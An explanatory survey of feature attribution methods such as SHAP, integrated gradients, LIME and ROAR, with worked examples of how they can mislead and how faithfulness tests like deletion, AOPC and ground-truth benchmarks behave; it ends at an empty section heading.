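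### How SHAP fills in the missing features

SHAP reveals features one at a time and must fill in values for those it has not yet revealed. The interventional version draws these values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the revealed features.

Suppose a model simply outputs its first input, f = x₁, and the second input, x₂, is always an exact copy of the first. Both have a mean of 0 in the data, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The average output then depends on what SHAP has revealed:

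| Revealed features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, the average rises from 0 to 1 when SHAP reveals x₁, whichever feature comes first, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In the conditional version, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is 1, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.5, even though the model never uses x₂.

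The interventional scores describe this model correctly, but to compute them SHAP has to run the model on inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. Training does little to constrain what a network does with impossible inputs, and Slack and colleagues exploited this with their rigged loan model. Anders and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can change a model's explanations without changing its behaviour on ordinary data.

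The right version depends on the question. Interventional scores measure how the model uses a feature, and conditional scores measure what a feature reveals about the output. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, Bank of England staff blog, June 2026) describes the 2019 Apple Card case, in which women appeared to get lower credit limits than similar men although gender was not an input. If an auditor added gender to the list of features, its interventional score would be zero because the model doesn't use it. A conditional score could reveal that the limits vary with gender, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses gender.

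Conditional scores are also hard to compute, because they require estimating how all the features vary together. Cickovic and Serafino consider them impractical for routine use. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but used the interventional version in their experiments, and most software does the same. The theorem about guessing covers the interventional version. Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result for the conditional version but did not prove it.

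### Irrelevant features with high scores

The copied feature gets credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. But SHAP can give misleading rankings even when all features are independent and the two versions agree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave the first examples, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such examples exist for any number of features above a small minimum.

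Their proofs rely on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. All other features are irrelevant.

One of their examples has four yes-or-no features and works like a burglar alarm. The alarm sounds when its switch is on and exactly one of three doors is open. In the case being explained, the switch is on and all three doors are closed, so the alarm is silent. The closed doors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. But if every combination of doors and switch is equally likely, SHAP gives the switch a score of 0.17 and each door −0.12, so the switch ranks first.

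The score for the switch is calculated correctly. Averaged over all the positions of the doors, turning the system on makes the alarm more likely to sound. But the score is a poor explanation of why the alarm is currently silent, because it includes situations in which a door is open.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an even simpler case with two binary features. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ is 0 and 1.5 when x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Revealing x₁ first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Revealing x₂ first raises it to 1.25, and revealing x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The score for x₁ is the average of these two changes, which is 0, while x₂ scores 0.25. With the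 single baseline (0, 0) instead of an average, x₂ still scores higher than x₁ (1 compared with 0.5).

The proofs show that such functions exist, but not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva also give lower bounds on how many there are. With four yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, and this guaranteed share shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Huang and Marques-Silva call the bounds fairly loose, so the true share could be much larger. The bounds also don't show how often training produces such functions.

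NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend reading the public reviews. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the possible objections that other definitions of Shapley values exist and that counterexamples should come from practical, complex classifiers. Another objection is that the examples treat class labels as numbers so that SHAP can average them. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé responded in *The Explanation Game* (2025) with a model whose inputs and outputs vary continuously. For the input (1, 1), the feature that determines the output again gets a score of 0. This answers the objection about labels, but they still built the model to serve as a counterexample.

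By then they no longer rejected Shapley values as such. They proposed to keep averaging over orders but to replace the quantity divided among the features. Instead of the model's average output, they use a value that is 1 if the revealed features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. In the alarm example, each door then gets a third and the switch gets zero. Irrelevant features always score zero under this method.

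The new scores add up to 1 instead of the change in the output. They are also never negative, so they don't show which features counted against a prediction. For large models, checking whether a set of features is sufficient for all possible inputs takes too long, so Marques-Silva and colleagues check it only on a sample, and the guarantee applies only to that sample. They found almost no agreement between the new rankings and those of SHAP. They took this as further evidence against SHAP, but two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong.

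### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

If x₂ is a copy of x₁, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ are equally accurate, and which one training produces may depend on chance. The interventional scores are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second. Each pair is correct for its model, but retraining may change which feature is most important.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026) proves that if features are collinear, which means strongly correlated with each other, no ranking of features by their overall importance in a model can be faithful, stable and complete. Overall importance can be measured, for example, by the average size of a feature's SHAP scores. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's scores, stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it puts every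 pair of features in order. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to the one used for scores that add up.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose two features are collinear, and the first has the higher score in one good model but the second has the higher score in another. A ranking that orders every pair must place one of these features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it places the same feature higher for both models, so it disagrees with one model's scores. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They argue that ordinary training on collinear features will produce such pairs of models. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

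Conditional scores don't avoid the problem if the two features have equal effects and play the same role in the data. When one feature is an exact copy of the other, the two scores are equal. But if the copy is imperfect, so that x₁ averages 0.9 when x₂ is 1, then x₁ scores 0.55 and x₂ scores 0.45 for the model that reads x₁, and the scores swap for the model that reads x₂.

How often the order flips depends on how different the features' effects are. In simulations with a correlation of 0.7, two models ranked a pair of features with equal effects in opposite orders about half the time, but never when the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, two of the paper's experiments conflict. For the same difference in effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in the other.

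As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds and averages their SHAP importances. Features with equal effects come out roughly tied, and the user reports a tie instead of an arbitrary order. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some pairs need more models; the order of two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset still flipped 30% of the time with 25 models and stopped flipping only with 50.

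Cickovic and Serafino tested how well four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, rank features by importance when the features are correlated. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of features plus noise, fitted four kinds of model to it, and compared the methods' rankings with the ranking by true weight. With independent features, agreement was almost perfect. With a typical correlation of only 0.2, median agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means an identical ranking.

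However, a fitted model may rely on x₂ in place of a correlated x₁. A perfectly faithful explanation of that model would then disagree with the true weights, so the experiment is only weak evidence that attributions misdescribe the model. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one score per group, which also avoids choosing between near-copies.

The collinearity theorem doesn't restrict explanations of one fixed model. Someone explaining why a bank's current model refused a loan can give up stability and rank the features by that model's own scores. Caraker and colleagues say they are not criticising SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. But they take those scores for granted, since "faithful" in their theorem only means that a ranking agrees with them. An average over 25 models describes what such models tend to rely on and may hide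 how the one in use differs. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that retraining could change the order of correlated features.

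## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

The collinearity theorem assumes that each model's attribution scores are correct. Checking those scores is hard because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. Researchers therefore usually test the prediction that removing an important feature will change the output.

### The deletion test

To run a deletion test, a researcher ranks the features by their attribution scores, removes the top one (usually by replacing it with a neutral value) and runs the model again. The researcher then removes the remaining features one at a time, in order, and plots the model's output at each step. With a good ranking, the curve falls quickly, so the area under it is small.

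*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) uses a model simple enough to check by hand: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄. All four features equal 1, so the output is 1. Each feature's correct attribution score is its coefficient, and removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Removed so far | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| x₄, x₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
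| x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0 | 1.0 |

The average of the last four drops is 0.75. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For N features,

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i features in the ranking)]

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N.

An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the features, most important first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly. This produces the same partial inputs as removing the least important features first, but in the opposite order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the two procedures give the same information if they use the same replacement value. Researchers usually black out pixels for deletion and blur them for insertion, so the results can differ.

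For text, a researcher may want to test a short list of important words, R, instead of a full ranking. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for this:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output falls when R is missing. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a low score means R alone nearly preserves the output. Edin and colleagues compute both for a full ranking of features, where comprehensiveness is the AOPC with the most important features removed first and sufficiency is the AOPC with the least important removed first. In the example, comprehensiveness is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.5.

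These two measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives the review "superb, never boring" a score of 1 for being positive. Without "never" the score is 0.6, and without "superb" it is 0.9. "Superb" alone scores 0.6 and "never" alone scores 0. If an explanation may name only one word, "never" has the better comprehensiveness (0.4 against 0.1), but "superb" has the better sufficiency (0.4 against 1, where lower is better). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that neither result is a measurement error. Highlighting a word doesn't specify whether the output depends on that word or whether the word alone would be enough to produce it, so the person using the explanation has to decide which claim to test.

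The review also shows why one ranking may not be best at every step. The best single word to keep is "superb", but the best pair is "never boring", which doesn't include "superb". Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also gives the best set of every size, but only if each best set contains the smaller ones.

### Two reasons, either of which is enough

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone with a recent default (x₁ = 1) or a very low income (x₂ = 1). Its output is f = max(x₁, x₂), where 1 means refusal. One applicant has both problems, so the input is (1, 1). The baseline is an approved applicant with neither, (0, 0).

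Removing just one problem doesn't change the decision, because the other still leads to a refusal. A researcher who removes features one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The Shapley calculation gives the full credit of 1 to whichever problem is added first, so each gets an average of 0.5 over the two orders.

A deletion test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones here. The first removal produces a drop of 0 and the second a drop of 1, so the AOPC is 0.5 in either order. If the bank refused only applicants with both problems, the first removal would produce the full drop, and the AOPC would be 1.

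Another measure, infidelity, tests the sizes of the scores instead of their order. It is the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs. The Shapley scores predict a drop of 0.5 for each single removal, when no drop occurs, and correctly predict a drop of 1 for removing both. If the three removals count equally, the infidelity is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. Scores of one third each lower it to 0.11, although they no longer add up to the output. No pair of scores reaches zero, because each score would have to be 0 while their sum was 1. This conflict arises because one number per feature cannot describe two features that can each substitute for the other. Edin and colleagues point out the same conflict in a related test.

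For some purposes, the choice between these answers is clear. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule forbids leaving any of them out. In the example, removing one feature at a time would produce a notice with no reasons on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that ranks reasons by their Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. That procedure would give both reasons equal weight, but this doesn't mean that fixing only one would help the applicant.

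### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with most of its pixels removed is unlike any image the network was trained on. If the output changes, the removed pixels may have been important, or the change may be due to the image being so unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the altered photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like them.

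The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 methods and found that the ranking changed with the value that replaced the removed pixels. They proved that the ranking can change even when the model is only a weighted sum of the pixels. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by the pixel's value times its weight, so integrated gradients is among the methods that get the best possible score. If random noise is added to the pixel instead, the average change depends only on the weight, so plain gradients do best.

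Insertion tests gave a more stable order, but Picard and colleagues found that this was because the tests start from very unnatural images, and 80% of the score comes from steps at which the images are still far from the training data. No common replacement both removed the information and kept the images realistic. For most replacements, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues reached a better compromise by designing a replacement for each network that leaves the network's last layer before the output close to zero.

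### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the accuracy a network loses because information was removed from the accuracy it loses because the altered images look unlike its training data. They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the maps identified the informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be.

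They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative. They deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as the most important and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment covered 18 variants of attribution methods and three collections of photographs, with five networks trained for each setting. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, the largest collection, after removing 90% of the pixels:

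| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Plain gradients | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Hooker and colleagues reported in 2018 that three popular methods did worse than choosing pixels at random. The two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, start from plain gradients for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. The researchers could not explain why these two did so well, but noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

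The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose a network recognises a bird only by its beak, and the attribution map correctly highlights the beak. If the beak is removed, a new network can learn to use the wings, so accuracy hardly falls and ROAR penalises a correct map. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluated model is different and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy. They removed different fractions of the pixels, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once all the redundant features were gone. That can reveal redundancy in the data, but it can't show which of the redundant features the original network used.

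Retraining also introduces new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if the pixels removed are exactly those of a bird, the network could learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased toward less scattered attribution maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later version designed to reduce the clues from the shape of the removed area. Even maps that ignore the network score better when they are less scattered. On photographs of birds, the retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed,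 but 28% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may owe part of their success to this bias, since they remove pixels in compact regions.

Song and colleagues also use a small example to prove that an attribution can get a good ROAR result without reflecting the model. Each input consists of two coin tosses, and the label is the result of the first. An informative attribution marks the toss the model relies on, which may be either one. Another attribution marks the first toss whatever the model does. It contains no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR result because removing the first toss always makes the label unpredictable.

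### Comparing one model with another

Researchers often use AOPC to decide which of two models has more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues show why this is a mistake with a second weighted sum, 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄. Its correct attributions have a comprehensiveness of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the first model's. Both sets of attributions are fully correct, but the second model relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls faster when features are removed. Redundancy also affects the highest possible value, which is 0.5 for the bank that refuses people with either problem and 1 for the bank that refuses only people with both.

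They correct for this by finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for the particular model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For the first weighted sum, the limits are 0.5 and 0.75, so the correct ranking now gets 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, and 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, the team used a search that builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. With five candidates, the search took about ten minutes on a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), but models trained on one collection of news articles needed 1,000 candidates.

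The limits varied widely among real language models. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it barely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model. On the news articles, the comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation had a correlation of 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, including some that tested whether a new way of training makes a model easier to explain.

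Normalisation corrects the scale, but the highest-scoring ranking is still only the best one for a particular way of removing words. Edin and colleagues replaced words with the special mask symbol that models such as BERT are trained with. GPT-2 has no such symbol, so they used its end-of-text symbol, which GPT-2 was not trained to treat as a missing word. Møller and colleagues optimised for the test directly by training a second network to produce image attributions with the largest possible insertion area. A high insertion score for such a method is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the insertion test is sound.

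### Tests that reward keeping more words

Some recent tests for language models keep each word in the text with a probability equal to its attribution score and blank out the rest. The sufficiency version then measures how close the model's next-word predictions stay to the original ones. This method is meant to be less disruptive than deleting all the low-scoring words at once.

Huang and Chan showed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) that these tests favour methods that give high scores to everything. (Decoder-only models, such as Llama, write text one token at a time.) On film reviews, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and had a sufficiency score of 0.089, where higher is better in this version. Random attributions kept 80 words and did better, with a score of 0.132, because the model had more of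 the review to read.

They correct for this by making every method keep the same expected share of the words. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4 without changing the order. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

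With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both of the main models tested, but they still beat several real methods on the corresponding comprehensiveness test. Most methods did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

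### Interventions the model was trained to handle

The company Guide Labs addressed the problem of strange inputs in the definition of faithfulness itself. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a word, and a stated tolerance. It must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of these interventions to within the tolerance.
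- Validity: training prepared the model for the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

By this standard, gradient methods tend to fail on agreement, because a tiny change can have a different effect from removing a word. SHAP and other removal methods often fail on validity. Guide Labs trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct texts with masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. ROAR also makes the altered inputs familiar, but by training a new model after the attributions are computed. Steerling-8B learns to handle missing words before any attributions are computed, so the tested model is the one in use.

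Whether scores count as faithful under this definition depends on which interventions are chosen. Suppose the bank's model had learned to handle missing information. If the interventions were only single removals, scores of 0 for both problems would be perfectly faithful, because neither removal has an effect on its own. If they also included removing both problems at once, those scores would no longer meet the definition. A claim of faithfulness in this sense should come with a list of the interventions used.

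### When methods contradict one another

Without a trusted test, many practitioners run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They rarely compared the sizes of the scores, because different methods use different scales.

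Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods. One network predicted whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, would rate a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. For news articles, the methods usually put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. Agreement on images depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

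A more recent paper, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), compared SHAP and LIME on models of credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features overall but ranked them differently. The correlation between their rankings of those eight was 0.43, which could easily be chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP.

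Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the bank example, removing one feature at a time gives scores of 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same way of filling in missing features and the same kinds of altered inputs. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

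Few people check this. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of practitioners. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that they are faithful either, since two methods with similar formulas can share a fault.

### From behaviour to mechanism

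Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity all measure behavioural faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* rewrote eight such measures in a common form, and each uses only the model's outputs for the original input and for altered ones. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same result for the same attribution, however different their internal steps are. ROAR is an even less direct test of the original network's internal steps, because it measures only the behaviour of newly trained networks.

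Behavioural tests can still rule out some claims about mechanism. If removing a feature changes the output, the network cannot be ignoring that feature. But an unchanged output does not show that the network ignores it. For network A and the input (3, 1), deleting x₂ would not change the output, because the network uses x₂ twice and the two effects cancel. The output may also stay the same when features are redundant, since removing one leaves the others to produce the same result.

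Even a large drop doesn't show how the network used the feature. Each step of a deletion test runs the network on a new input, which it may process differently. To test a claim about an internal step, a researcher has to change that step and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The Guide Labs definition covers such tests, because its interventions can alter internal variables as well as words. Steerling-8B has a layer just before its output in which the contributions of named concepts, plus a remainder, add up exactly to the score for each possible next token. Changing a concept there directly tests its role in that last step, but doesn't show how the earlier layers computed the concept from the text.

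## Do attributions find the right features when the answer is known?

Instead of using deletion tests, a researcher can build a case with a known answer. For example, they could add a small watermark to every X-ray that shows a cancer, train a network on the images and check whether its heat maps highlight the watermark. But the network might learn to recognise the cancers from the tumours, as a doctor would, and a correct map would then not highlight the watermark.

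For example, in *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Anyone who compared attributions with the features the network was meant to use would have penalised a correct map for leaving out the centre.

Researchers have avoided this problem by making the labels unpredictable without the clue, by disconnecting parts of the input from the output, or by writing the network's weights by hand.

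### Labels that only the clue can predict

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues randomly labeled photographs of two bird species as positive or negative. They then altered all the positive photographs in the same way, for example by adding a watermark, and left the negative ones unchanged. A network that doesn't use the watermark can expect an accuracy of 50%, so a network with an accuracy above 95% must be using it. More generally, if each photograph keeps its original label with probability r, a network that doesn't use the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).

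The network may recognise a negative photograph by the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the whole area where a watermark could appear as the correct region for both kinds of photograph.

They trained 100 networks, each on images with one of five alterations: blurred margins, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the correct region. A correct map would score close to 100%, and a random map would score the percentage of the image that the region covered. SHAP did better than the other four methods tested (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME), with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average.

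The results also depended on the kind of clue. Most methods found a watermark more easily when its presence was the clue than when its absence was. LIME can cover up a watermark and measure what changes, but covering parts of an image that has no watermark is unlikely to create one. Making a clue more visible consistently helped only SHAP, and only with watermarks. None of the methods was reliable for faint clues, which are the ones people are most likely to miss on their own.

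The 100% standard is slightly too strict, because the design guarantees which features the network needs to be accurate, while a heat map shows which features affect its score. If the bird's plumage moved the score from 0.97 to 0.99, the predicted label would stay the same, but a faithful map would attribute some of the score to the plumage.

Zhou and colleagues used the same design to test attention weights on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, so it was clearly using these words. Yet the words received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. The likely reason is that the network read each review in both directions before computing attention, which causes the mixing of information between words that Lyu and colleagues discuss.

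### Regions cut off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid. In their fully disconnected setup, DiFull, the network processed each photograph separately and had a separate classifier for each. The score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three, so any attribution outside the top-left quarter was wrong. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class of object as the top-left one, to test whether attribution methods would wrongly highlight it.

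They computed 2,000 attributions per method and measured how much of the positive attribution fell in the correct quarter. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored close to 1. Covering one patch at a time also worked well.

Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same class. It averages the gradients over the whole grid before weighting the activations, so it loses the information about which photograph mattered. RISE, which covers many random parts of the image at once, also did poorly because it assigns importance to pixels in the wrong photographs when they happen to be visible alongside important pixels in the right one.

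The gradient methods pass the DiFull test almost automatically, because the output's gradient is exactly zero for a disconnected pixel. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot show whether a method picks the right pixels within the correct quarter. When they left all four photographs connected to the output, the gradient methods put positive attribution outside the target photograph almost as often as inside it. Some of the attribution outside the target may have been correct, since a second dog in the grid can raise the score for the first dog's breed.

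*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), a follow-up with seven networks, found that layer-wise relevance propagation also passed DiFull. But it showed that a network can be rebuilt to compute the same function in a way that makes the positive-only rule give high scores to pixels that don't affect the output. A method that passes DiFull with one version of a network may therefore fail with another.

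### Mechanisms written into the weights

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues did not train a network at all. They set the weights by hand so that the network would find the most common colour among the patches in an image. For each colour, a small group of units checks every pixel:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I equals 1 if the pixel has exactly the required amount of red, green or blue, and 0 otherwise. If all three match, C is 3 − 2 = 1. If any differs, the sum is at most 2 and C is 0. Later layers count the matches for each colour. Only the pixels in the coloured patches therefore matter, and they all matter equally. The network had 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image network.

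Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the background colour, a very dark grey with a brightness of 20 out of 255. Covering patches of the image also failed with black and passed with the background colour. LIME, which divides an image into segments and scores each one as a whole, passed with one segmentation program and failed with another.

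DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but not the direction of their effects. It gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of the same colour, even though they all have the same effect. Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that counted in favour of the answer, but its maps were blurry. It is not designed to show pixels that count against the answer.

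Zhang and colleagues knew the correct attributions, so they could also check the insertion and deletion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared the result with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.61 for deletion but only 0.42 for insertion. They then added units that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images, and the correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. This supports the objection that removing pixels may measure a network's reaction to strange images instead of the importance of the pixels.

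*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) built many smaller networks, each with one mechanism, and trained other networks on the same data for comparison. All the attribution methods did well when the mechanism was a weighted sum, but less well when it was cancellation.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x − 10c), where x is a symptom that raises a patient's risk and c is a treatment that cancels the effect. When x = 3 and c = 1, the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, where x and c are both 0.

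| Attribution | x | c |
|---|---|---|
| Answer by the benchmark's rule | 3 | −3 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |

All three rows add up to 0, so completeness doesn't help to choose between them. Integrated gradients gives no credit to either feature because the ReLU unit is off all the way from the baseline to the input. Shapley values show the conflict because one of the two orders adds the symptom before the treatment.

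Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better. An interaction here means that a yes-or-no feature changes another feature's weight.

| Method | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
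| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes from errors in the estimates. Like LIME, KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs, and both methods performed poorly when the network was far from a weighted sum.

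Part of the error for interactions comes from the benchmark's rule for dividing credit. Suppose income counts double for older applicants, so an income of 3 gives an older applicant 6 points. The benchmark's rule assigns all 6 points to income and none to age, because age has no effect when income is zero. Shapley values assign 4.5 to income and 1.5 to age. Both divisions describe the same mechanism correctly, so even someone who wrote the network's weights by hand has to choose a rule to decide which scores are correct.

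Lee and colleagues also tested networks whose slope changes suddenly, as ReLU(x − 100) does when x passes 100. They had no correct scores for these networks, so they measured how much an attribution could change when the input changed slightly. In trained networks, this sensitivity was about 1 for Shapley sampling, 18 for integrated gradients and 97 for gradient times input. Methods that rely more on the slope at a single point are less stable near these sudden changes.

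DeepLIFT did badly on a network with irrelevant features because a bug in Captum, a widely used attribution library, applied a normalisation step at the wrong output. Fixing the bug reduced DeepLIFT's error from 62.9 to 0.

### Clues that the user doesn't suspect

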